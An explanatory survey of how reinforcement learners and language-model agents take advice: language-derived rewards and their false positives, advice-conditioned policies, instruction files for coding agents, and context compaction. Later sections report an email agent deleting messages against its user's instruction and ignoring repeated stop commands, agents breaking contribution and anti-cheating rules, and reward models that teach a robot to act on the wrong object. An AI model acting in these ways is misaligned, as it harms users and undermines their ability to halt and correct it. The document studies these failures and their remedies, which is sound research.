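Biele, Rieskamp and Gonzalez (2009), in *Computational Models for the Combination of Advice and Individual Learning*, ran two experiments in which some participants received good or bad advice before choosing repeatedly among several options. They compared six models: four that added advice to reinforcement learning, one Bayesian model and one without advice. The best model assumed that people value outcomes more when they come from a recommended option. It correctly predicted that people would follow the advice at first, then explore other options, and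 finally return to the recommended one. It also predicted that good advice would affect learning more than bad advice.

*The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (2011) later tested this more directly. Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues had 21 people choose repeatedly from four decks of cards while in a brain scanner. Each person had a form on which an earlier player had marked a recommended deck. The earlier players had a reason to advise well, and 16 of the 21 recommendations were good. Another deck had the same distribution of gains and losses as the recommended one, so experience gave people no reason to prefer either. They chose the recommended deck 41.5% of the time and the equivalent deck 21.5% of the time, and the preference lasted throughout the experiment.

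The effect of a starting belief alone would have faded. Models with a repeated bonus fitted the choices much better, and removing the bonus from a model with both mechanisms worsened the fit more than removing the starting belief did. The two best models were the one with only the bonus, which was about 40 times more likely than a model without advice, and the one with both, which was about 30 times more likely. The model with both ranked first on a criterion that penalises extra parameters less. The evidence for a lasting bonus is therefore stronger than the evidence against a starting belief, and people may well use both.

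People still learned from experience despite the bonus. Those given bad advice chose the good decks less often in the first half, but nearly caught up in the second. Only five people received bad advice, so this is weak evidence about how quickly people abandon it.

This kind of bonus is not potential-based, and it resembles the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles. It was safer in the card game because each choice stood alone, so there was no loop to exploit. In simulations of 100 choices, Biele and colleagues found that learners with the bonus usually earned more than learners with a starting belief, even when half of the advice was bad. They did worse when learning was difficult and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option look better than a good one.

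In *Instructional Control of Reinforcement Learning* (2009), Doll and colleagues had participants choose between stimuli with different probabilities of reward, after wrongly telling them that a particular one was among the best or worst. The instructions continued to influence choices despite evidence against them. The best-fitting model supported the explanation that the instruction distorted learning, rather than that people learned the true probabilities but overrode them when choosing. In this model, a confirmation bias magnified outcomes consistent with the instruction and reduced the effect of the rest. For example, if someone told that an option is good counts each gain of 1 as 1.5 and each loss of 1 as 0.5, an option that wins and loses equally often seems to earn 0.5 per choice on average, although its true average is zero.

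*The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) provides causal evidence about where this influence comes from. Researchers applied a weak electric current intended to increase activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in deliberate control. Participants who received the current took longer to learn that their instructions were wrong.

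## Turning sentences into reward

In the shaping methods described so far, a programmer had to turn each piece of advice into numbers. Later programs do this automatically. Some score how well an agent's behaviour matches an English sentence, and others write reward function code from a description.

### LEARN

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) built a network called LEARN that rewards an agent for following a sentence. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a character climbs ladders, dodges skulls and collects keys. The game is hard for reinforcement learners because rewards are rare. LEARN could give the agent some reward along the way for following a sentence such as "jump over the skull while going to the left".

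For training data, the researchers cut 20 recordings of people playing into 2,708 three-second clips. Three online workers watched each clip and wrote what they would tell a friend to do to play the same way. The researchers threw out sets of generic remarks such as "Good game!" but did not correct spelling or grammar, so one of the 6,870 remaining descriptions reads "ladder dwon and running this away".

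LEARN summarises a stretch of play as an action-frequency vector of 18 numbers, one for each action in the game. Each number is the fraction of time steps on which the player took that action. If a player presses left on 6 steps out of 10 and down on the other 4, the vector has 0.6 for left, 0.4 for down and 0 for every other action.

The network takes a vector and a sentence, and outputs the probability p_R that they are related and the probability p_U that they are not. Its positive examples pair a vector with a description of the same clip. Its negative examples pair a vector with a different description chosen at random, or a description with a random vector. The network isn't given the names of the actions, so it has to learn from the examples which of the 18 numbers corresponds to the word "left".

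The game-playing agent then trains with an extra reward. At each step t, LEARN computes the vector f_t for everything the agent has done so far and turns the network's output into a potential:

φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

The extra reward is the difference between successive potentials, γφ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1}). For example, if p_R rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the agent gains 0.2 before discounting. Because this extra reward is potential-based, it doesn't change the task's best policy.

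### The fifteen tasks

Goyal and colleagues set 15 tasks, each with a fixed start and goal. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Workers wrote three descriptions of a correct path for each task, and the researchers trained ten agents on each description and ten without language.

After 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward had completed an average of 1,529 successful episodes, against 903 for agents without it. The language-reward agents had reached 903 after about 358,000 steps. They learned significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in 1, with no clear difference in the other 3. The researchers also stopped the learning and ran each final policy for another 10,000 steps. Agents trained with the language reward did significantly better in 8 tasks, with no significant difference in the other 7.

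The rewards reflected what the sentences said and what they left out. In one task the agent had to go left and then down a ladder. With the description "go to the left and then go down the ladder", LEARN's score correlated positively with pressing down (0.36). Another worker's description, "move to the left and go under the skulls", didn't mention the ladder. With that description the correlation was −0.63, and the agents learned no faster than agents without language.

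Language slowed learning in one task, which involved jumping. For "Jump once then down", the score barely correlated with the jump action (0.07) but clearly correlated with moving left (0.51). Goyal and colleagues suggest that the network confused the two because players often jump while moving sideways, and people use the same word for a jump in any direction.

### What action counts leave out

An action-frequency vector doesn't record the order of actions. Suppose a ladder is six steps to the left, and the instruction is again to go left and then down the ladder:

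| Run | Actions | What happens | Final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left 6 times, then down 4 times | The character walks to the ladder and climbs down | left 0.6, down 0.4 |
| B | Down 4 times, then left 6 times | The character stands still, then walks to the top of the ladder | left 0.6, down 0.4 |

If the network gives this vector a p_R of 0.9, both runs end with a potential of 0.8. As with any potential-based reward, the intermediate terms cancel, so both runs receive the same discounted total of γ¹⁰ × 0.8 minus the starting potential, and only the game's own reward can differ between them.

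The vector also contains nothing about what is on the screen, so LEARN cannot use "avoid the skulls". Goyal and colleagues think LEARN helped anyway because most objects in this game allow only one kind of interaction. That would not be true in a hospital. The linen robot might be told to keep out of the corridor while the floor is wet, but the same actions produce the same counts of forward moves and turns on a wet floor as on a dry one, so LEARN could encourage the robot to turn more often, but not specifically when the floor is wet.

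### Rewards for completing a list of instructions

An earlier design, from *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017), did use the screen. Its agent received a list of instructions for Montezuma's Revenge, such as "Climb down the ladder", "Jump to the rope" and "Get the key". One network converted two successive frames of the game into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the current instruction. The researchers trained the networks so that the dot product of the two lists of numbers (the sum of the products of matching entries) was positive if the frames showed the instruction completed, and negative otherwise. During play, a positive result earned the agent a small reward and moved it on to the next instruction, so the order of the instructions mattered.

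The agent scored 500 points after 10 million frames, while an ordinary learner of the same type scored 0.1. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the best agent on a public leaderboard. But these scores don't show how much the language reward contributed, because the policy also received the instruction as an input. In a preliminary test by Kaplan and colleagues, an agent rewarded for reaching hand-picked places in the first room, without any language, averaged 400 points. Much of the benefit may have come simply from having intermediate goals.

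They also tried a hand-coded bonus in Breakout for keeping the paddle under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. Early in training, the agent scored more than three times as many points as one without these extra rewards, but by the end it was doing worse than that agent. They suggest that the advice had become less useful because the ball moves faster than the paddle can in later rounds. The bonus was not potential-based, so there was no guarantee that the agent could learn to ignore it once it stopped helping.

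### Credit for partly following a sentence

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argued that language rewards had looked good partly because researchers compared them with weak learners. They returned to Montezuma's Revenge with a stronger baseline, an agent that also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They simulated the language reward by comparing the agent's path with stored correct paths, so that they could test the idea apart from the errors of any one network. They also trained a real network on 5,000 labelled clips.

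| Language reward added to the curious agent | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated: only for a full match in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated: also half reward for a partial match | 0.183 | 73% |
| Simulated: partial matches count, in any order | 0.051 | 17% |
| Real network | 0.069 | 17% |

The learning score is higher when an agent wins earlier and more often. Even a perfect language reward gave no significant advantage over curiosity alone, and generous rewards seriously hurt performance. When the order of the instructions didn't count, the agent kept heading for the door named in the last one, even though it needed a key to open that door.

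Without the curiosity bonus, the ordinary learner failed completely, but adding the perfect language reward raised its success rate to 100%. So language can help a learner that explores badly, which fits LEARN's gains over a baseline with no curiosity bonus. Language rewards help less when the learner already explores well, and faulty ones do more harm.

### Reward code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program. For the linen robot, the key line might be:

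`reward = 20 * delivered - 10 * (in_corridor and floor_wet)`

Code like this expresses the condition exactly, but only if the robot's simulator has a variable for a wet floor. It also changes which policy is best, as a safety rule should.

Two systems from 2023 showed that GPT-4 could write useful rewards for simulated robots. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and an outline of the objects and functions in the simulator. GPT-4 wrote the reward as code, and the system ran it and returned any error messages for GPT-4 to fix. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards matched or outperformed policies trained on rewards written by human experts.

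*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added a search over reward functions. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained a policy on each. The system kept the best reward function and gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part had changed during training, which GPT-4 used to write 16 improved versions. After five such rounds, the rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

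Eureka chooses the best reward by a fitness score that people supply, so it can fail to follow advice about something the score omits. If the linen robot's fitness score counts only deliveries, and detours take time, the search will favour reward functions with a small penalty for wet corridors or none. It could then discard the advice before the final policy is trained. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's written comments, for a simulated humanoid learning to run. The resulting runner was slower than the one from the ordinary search, but most of the 20 people who watched both preferred it.

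More recent methods try to shorten the search. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) does no search, yet it matched methods that search over several rounds when tested on six unfamiliar robot-hand tasks. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a complex task into simple subtasks and gives each its own reward.

### False positives from image-language models

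Reward code is little use to a real robot that has only a camera and no variable for "the lid is on the pot". An image-language model, trained on pictures and text together, can instead score how well a video of the robot matches the instruction. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), an early test, found that agents trained only on such scores also improved on the true reward, and that the two measures did not diverge within the training budget.

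In a test from *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a model with no special preparation scored a simulated robot arm on an assembly task with a nut. It often labelled the attempt a success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero.

This kind of error is a false positive, a reward for behaviour that doesn't follow the sentence. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, looked for its causes in models that measure how similar a video and a sentence are. They spoiled matching pairs by reversing the video, cutting off part of it, swapping the order of two steps, or putting "do not" in front of the instruction. The models still gave the spoiled pairs high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. The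 failure with "do not" is especially bad for advice, because much of it is about what to avoid. A model with this fault could reward the linen robot for entering the wet corridor.

In all three of their test games, agents with these language rewards did worse than agents with no extra reward. To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers took a perfect reward signal and either removed some correct rewards or added small false ones. The false rewards did more harm. This makes sense because an agent that finds a false reward goes back for more of it, while an agent that misses one correct reward can still find others.

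One remedy is to set a stricter standard for success. *VLAW* (2026) counts a robot's attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts. Huang, Liu and colleagues give a reward only once, when similarity passes a high threshold, and reduce it for instructions that the model marks as complete suspiciously often. For one of their models, this tripled the score in a navigation game but lowered it in a survival game.

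Gumbsch and colleagues instead reword the instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and a program tests each on a few demonstrations. A wording's score is the share of unfinished moments that the reward model correctly rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of successes it recognises. An instruction that makes the reward model always answer "no" therefore scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so they run it several times from different starting points. The reworded instructions led to better policies in simulation, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot from the model's rewards alone.

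Better training data also helps. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. Most robot videos show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with different instructions. Of 22 models they tested, theirs had the smallest average error, 0.67 points, compared with 0.91 for Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and counted successes in 20 trials of each:

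| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

### Opening the wrong drawer

Success rates cannot show whether a policy has learned which object an instruction refers to. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CriticHack* by telling a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three. They trained its policy on rewards from Robometer, another model that scores robot videos. Robometer seemed reliable by the usual checks because it separated successes from failures well and the robot's success rate rose during training. But the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often.

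The cause was how Robometer scored the robot's early attempts. Opening the wrong drawer earned 0.61 on average, almost as much as opening the right one (0.64). Most other failures achieved little and scored low. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures.

Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard formula for training that maximises reward while penalising departures from the original policy:

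new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

A larger β holds the policy closer to the original. Taking β = 0.5 as an illustration, and treating every attempt of one kind as earning the average for that kind, the formula gives results close to what they measured:

| Outcome | Before training | From the formula | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 30% | 27% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 23% | 25% |
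| Other failure | 69% | 47% | 48% |

Opening the right drawer and opening the wrong one both replace attempts that achieve little. When the researchers instead trained the robot on the simulator's record of success, its rate of opening the right drawer rose 14 points and its rate of opening the wrong one did not clearly change. RoboReward's model had the same fault as Robometer. Lee and colleagues had found that more accurate reward models train better policies, but they measured success rates, which would not reveal this problem.

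The formula also allows a check before training, in which the original policy makes some attempts and researchers see whether acting on the wrong object scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies. In one, where the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, training on Robometer raised the rate at which it stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%.

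They found a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, a program returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earns little reward, because the new images show that drawer in its original position. With this reward, the robot no longer learned to stack the decoy, and its success rate on that task rose from 19% to 82%. The fix suits instructions to act on a particular object, but it would not help with advice such as "don't knock over the vase", because the program would put the vase back before scoring.

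### What the policy keeps

In LEARN, the sentence affects the reward, and the reward changes the policy's weights, but the policy never receives the sentence itself. A policy trained with reward code doesn't receive the code either. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes a language model that writes the reward in advance and agents that then train and run without the model.

Some of these experiments did test behaviour after the language reward had stopped. In LEARN's final 10,000 steps, the policies no longer learned, so the reward could not influence them. Policies trained with language still succeeded, on average, more than twice as often as those trained without it. But Goyal and colleagues measured only whether the agent reached the goal, not whether it did so in the way the sentence described.

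Luo and colleagues did record what the robot acted on. They moved policies trained in simulation to a real arm without further training and ran 120 trials for each type of reward. The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 8% for the original policy and 10% for those trained on the simulator's record of success. A mistaken reading of a sentence can therefore persist after the reward based on it is gone. Neither test shows whether this behaviour would survive further training on the task's reward alone.

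Correcting the behaviour usually means more training. Xie and colleagues asked for a simulated four-legged robot to lie down, and it learned to do so upside down. After a user pointed out that its torso should be the other way up, the system wrote a new reward function and trained a new policy, which lay down correctly. If the hospital where the linen robot works lays flooring that is safe when wet, someone can delete the penalty from the reward code in seconds, but the robot will keep avoiding the corridor until it is retrained. Retraining may also change behaviour that nobody wanted to change.

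*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) notes that in methods like Eureka, thousands of weight updates follow each revision by the language model. Its method needs only a single trial after each revision, so adapting to a new task takes far fewer resources, but it performs worse on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

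## Advice given as input at the moment of acting

Designers can give a sentence of advice to the policy as an input, alongside the state, instead of turning it into reward. The policy is then π(a | s, c), the probability of action a in state s when the advice is c. A person can change c at any step without updating the weights.

### Policies that read a sentence

The network converts the sentence into a list of numbers and combines it with the numbers that describe the state. Training is the same as for any other policy, except that the sentence varies from run to run. The policy therefore learns what a sentence means only to the extent that the meaning affects its reward.

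Suppose a coach trains the linen robot by calling "take the detour" whenever the floor ahead is wet and "go ahead" whenever it is dry, and the robot earns 1 for each correct choice. The robot can also sense the floor. A policy that uses only the floor sensor earns 1 every time, and so does a policy that follows the coach, so the reward doesn't favour following advice. The difference appears only when the coach calls "go ahead" on new flooring that is safe when wet, and the policy that uses only the sensor takes the detour anyway.

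Reward teaches a policy to use a sentence only if different sentences sometimes require different actions in the same state. To arrange this, the designer could have the coach pick one of the two calls at random on the same wet floor, with a reward of 1 for obeying. A policy that ignores the coach then earns 0.5 on average, while one that obeys earns 1.

### Learning to follow a coach

In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) first trained agents to follow advice, then used advice to teach them new tasks. They used three simulated settings: a maze for a moving point, a maze for a four-legged "ant" robot, and a grid of rooms with doors, keys and boxes. The coach that gave the advice was usually a program. Its simplest advice named the next action or direction. Harder advice gave a point some way ahead, or a subgoal in words, such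 as "Open the blue door".

In the first phase, called grounding, the agent maximises the expected total of a reward r(s, a, c), which depends on the advice c as well as the state s and action a. The agent therefore earns reward for following the coach as well as for finishing the task. In the point maze, for instance, it earned a reward each time it reached another waypoint on the best route. The walls, start and goal changed from run to run, so it could not memorise a path.

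Agents learned the simple hints quickly but often failed to learn the harder ones from reward alone. The ant barely improved when its only advice was the position of the next waypoint. To get around this, Watkins and colleagues had the coach give a simple hint and a harder one at the same moment. An agent that already understood the simple hint acted on it, and a program recorded the states, the actions and the harder hints. The researchers then trained a new policy to choose the recorded actions from the states and the harder hints, without the simple ones. This worked even for kinds of advice that agents had failed to learn from reward.

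The form of a hint mattered as well as its content. An agent at (4, 7) can be sent to the waypoint (6, 7) by giving it either that position or the offset (2, 0). The agent could convert one to the other by adding or subtracting its own position, yet it learned far more easily from offsets. Grounding also failed when the advice was correlated with something the agent could see. If the coach says "open the door" only when a door is in front of the agent, the agent can learn to open doors without learning what the words mean.

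### Doing without the coach

In the next phase the coach guides the agent through a new task, and the agent's actions become training data for a policy that receives no advice. If τ is the description of the task, training adjusts this policy to maximise the average of

log π(a | s, τ)

over the recorded steps, which means making the recorded actions as probable as possible. The advice c has dropped out. This is distillation: the new policy learns to do without help what the old one did with it. The coach doesn't have to be present throughout, either. In a variant, the new policy acts by itself, the coach adds hints to the recording later, and the advice-following policy works out which actions those hints called for. In the mazes this did at least as well as live coaching, but in the grid of rooms it did worse.

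Watkins and colleagues counted each hint, demonstrated action or reward as one unit of supervision. In the point maze, the best kind of hint needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as reward given at every step, even including the units used for grounding. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic to count a sentence and a single number as equal effort. Ants coached by people in half-hour sessions did about as well as ants that had received 3,000 more units of programmed reward, but there were only two trials per condition.

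About half of the policies that followed harder hints in the grid of rooms did poorly on the new tasks and needed further training. In two of the ant mazes, agents trained on reward alone became nearly perfect after a million units, while the distilled policies levelled off below that.

The hints also covered only what to do next, not general advice. To teach the linen robot to avoid wet corridors, a coach would have to steer it around many of them, and the distilled policy would have to infer from the recordings that wet corridors were the ones to avoid, as it would from demonstrations. The lesson no longer depends on the coach being there, but nobody can withdraw it by changing a sentence, because the final policy doesn't take sentences as input.

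### Choosing which tip applies

General advice often comes as a list, most of which is irrelevant at any given moment. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) built an agent that learns which piece of advice to use. They tested it on Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game in which a player collects items and fights monsters. Each game comes with a short description of the goal and a document of tips on how to win. The tips change from game to game, so the agent has to read them.

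A small pretrained language model turns each sentence of the document into a list of numbers, and another network does the same for the current state. A selector scores how well each sentence fits the state, picks one, and keeps it for ten steps. The acting policy receives only the state and the chosen sentence. The selector learns from the reward that a separate network predicts for those ten steps, plus a small bonus when the chosen sentence's list of numbers is similar to those of the states that followed.

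Zhang and colleagues compared this agent with two earlier ones that read all the tips at once. One of these, Reader, also learns a model of the game and plans ahead with it. The other, txt2π, trained for 100 million steps in the results below, while Select-to-Act trained for one million. The last column gives results for a planner with access to the game's true simulator.

| Game | Select-to-Act | Reader | txt2π | Planner with simulator |
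|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple wording, fixed order | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, natural wording, shuffled | 79% | 63% | 50% | 97% |
| Two monsters, simple wording, fixed order | 60% | 50% | 24% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural wording, shuffled | 29% | 24% | 24% | 83% |

Selecting a tip seems to help most when the tips come in no fixed order, though results varied a good deal over the five runs. With one monster and shuffled natural wording, the standard deviation was 15 points for Select-to-Act and 18 for Reader. The two agents differ in more than how they read the tips, so a cleaner test would give the same acting policy all the tips at once. Zhang and colleagues don't report one. They varied how long the agent kept a tip and found that anything from 5 to 20 steps worked about equally well, but choosing again at every step made performance worse and less stable.

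Bar-Hillel had doubted that a program could pick out the few relevant premises from everything it had stored. Select-to-Act learns to make this kind of selection, but from at most 64 sentences. It picks only one sentence at a time, whereas McCarthy's airport example needed sixteen premises together. An agent with this design could select either "cider counts as alcohol" or "never serve alcohol to minors", but it would need both tips at once to conclude that it should not serve cider to a child.

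Training a selector on reward also does little to teach it to pick tips about things the reward leaves out, such as visitors slipping on the linen robot's wet tracks.

### Text in a language model's context

Agents built on language models understand ordinary sentences from the start, because the models have learned from huge amounts of text and companies usually train them further to follow instructions. Each time the model acts, the agent's software gives it a context, which is text containing the task, any advice and a record of events so far. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the context.

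Developers put standing advice in a system prompt at the start of the context. Programmers also keep instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, next to their code, and many coding agents load these automatically. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026).

An agent can also write advice for itself. In Reflexion, a 2023 system, the model wrote a criticism of its failed attempt, and the software stored the criticism for the next attempt. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They also warn that stored lessons can perpetuate mistakes, since a bad lesson misleads every later attempt that uses it.

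Advice given as text comes close to what McCarthy wanted from his advice taker, but it doesn't change the weights. A new session without the text starts from the old behaviour, unless developers have since trained the prompt's effect into the weights.

### How far coding agents follow their files

Advice in the context can take effect immediately. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories, with and without instruction files. The agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of this gap may arise because projects whose files mention a tool are the ones that need it. But on the same tasks, agents with a file ran more tests and used more of the project's own tools than agents without one.

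Agents comply less evenly in everyday work. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made in the same projects. For each instruction they could check, they had a language model write a script that tested whether the changes satisfied it. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never, and the pattern differed between agents. The scripts can't show why an agent complied, so an instruction to do what the agent would have done anyway counts as followed.

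Some advice never reaches the agent's context. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes tests on projects with written policies about contributions from AI. Without special prompting, agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations happened in runs where the agent never opened it. Agents showed partial compliance with rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but none with rules that required them to refuse the work or hand it to a person. Some of those tests were small, and a result of zero out of 30 is consistent with a true compliance rate of up to 11.6%.

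Following more rules also takes more reasoning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by developers, which averaged 641 words, increased the text GPT-5.2 generated while reasoning by 20%. Rules can also conflict. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex followed a general coding rule instead of a rule to do exactly what the task asked, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

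### Following a file without doing better

Agents that follow advice don't necessarily do better work. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, files written by developers raised the share of tasks solved by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Files written by language models lowered the share slightly and raised costs by 20% to 23%. Descriptions of how the code was organised didn't help agents find the right files any sooner.

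Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, compared no context file, a file always in the context, and a set of topic pages that the agent could look up. Claude Code solved 53%, 56% and 56% of its runs respectively, and Codex solved 59%, 57% and 53%. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed a 30-point difference almost half the time. In the near-misses, the agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that no sentence in the file would have prevented, which may explain why the files made no large difference.

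The files did change how the agents worked. One project's file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the file, 2.4 times with it and 1.7 times with the topic pages. This count is a better measure of the advice's effect than the success rate, because it tracks the behavior the advice addressed.

### The inbox case

A model can receive only a limited amount of text at once, and long sessions eventually exceed this limit. The agent's software then usually has a model summarise the session, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits a rule, the agent continues without it.

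In February 2026, an agent reportedly acted against instructions from Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. She sent "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", and finally ran to the computer to stop it. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts on his weblog.

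Yue said that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake". The deletions are well documented because she posted the conversation, but the diagnosis is her own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after her new messages. In another post, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

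Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, then recreated the situation 100 times with an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and a similar instruction. Their counts make it possible to separate the sessions by whether the summary had kept the rule:

| Condition | Sessions | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
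| After compaction, rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, user repeats the rule | 100 | 13 |

These results make Yue's explanation plausible. The last row also shows that losing the sentence is only part of the problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the user had just repeated the rule. In one session that Wang and colleagues show, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. When a summary does this, a restated rule conflicts with a false description of the task.

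In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern across seven models and 1,323 runs. Violations rose from 0% before compaction to 30% afterward. They stayed at 0% when the summary kept the rule and reached 38% when it did not.

### Which instructions disappear

Models can also follow advice less well while it is still in their context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites work finding that models tend to underuse material in the middle of a long context. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models follow a stated preference less well after only a few turns of other conversation. In their own inbox test, however, the agent followed the rule in every session until compaction, which came at 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

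Salle and colleagues studied compaction in stronger models, on tasks that required an agent to rebuild a program from scratch. The instructions included three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The software explicitly prompted the models to include constraints that should persist in their summaries. Even so, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Each summary draws on the one before it, so an omitted rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

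They could not show that these losses caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to write it down.

In 44 real coding sessions, the summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They lost 6% of feature requests, 36% of instructions about how to work, and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a feature request by looking at the half-finished program, but nothing in the program records that the user wanted to approve each change. So compaction most often loses advice in the strict sense, about what to do or avoid. This hardly affects success rates, because an agent can finish the job without the rule.

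Wang and colleagues report that only 17% of rules survived on average, far below the 81%. They mostly tested smaller open-weight models and inserted each rule at the start of a 100,000-token history. Many of these histories were joined together from separate sessions on similar topics. The 81% is probably closer to what users of leading coding agents experience, but the same method can do as badly as 17% under less favourable conditions.

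### Keeping a rule in the context

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule. Repeating it after compaction cut the share of inbox sessions with deletions from 30% to 13%. Wang and colleagues also found that summaries kept a rule more often if the user had stated it several times, stated it recently, or called it important. None of these measures made retention reliable, and the user has to notice that a rule needs repeating.

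Protecting the rule from summarization works much better. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read only the user's messages and copy any standing rules to a separate list, which the software added to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the rules. They then asked a model to choose between an action that obeyed the rule and one that broke it. It chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Chen's version keeps the rule's exact words in the context, which takes about 47 tokens, and it brought violations back to 0% in the main tests.

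Retrieval leaves advice in files until the agent looks it up. This saves space, and Khatri's topic pages changed behaviour at least as much as a file that was always present. But the system prompt in that study included an instruction to consult the pages. In the study of contribution rules, agents without such a reminder almost never opened the policy files. An agent has to suspect that a rule exists before it will search for it, so retrieval suits reference material better than prohibitions.

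People still need to be able to correct a protected rule. Deleting it from an instruction file takes seconds, but the agent may already have copied it into its plans, notes or summaries. Wang and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes restated a user's constraint while working, so they concluded that deleting the original sentence from a recorded session would not fully remove the rule.

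## Training language models on written principles and verbal feedback

A rule in a prompt stops working once it is removed from the prompt. To make a rule last, developers train the model to follow it without the prompt, usually by fine-tuning, or further training an already trained model on a narrower set of data or rewards. They first turn the rule into training data, which may be answers that follow the rule, judgements of answers, reasoning that refers to the rule, or documents that explain it.

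A language model might be trained on the rule "don't help a seller hide a known fault from a buyer". If a man asks for an advert for his car and adds that the brakes are failing but the buyer doesn't need to know, a model that has learned the rule would mention the brakes in the advert or explain why it won't leave them out. Each training method would turn this rule into different data.

### Context distillation

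Most language models can already follow a rule in their prompt, and context distillation uses this ability to produce examples. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, describe a version that goes back to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021:

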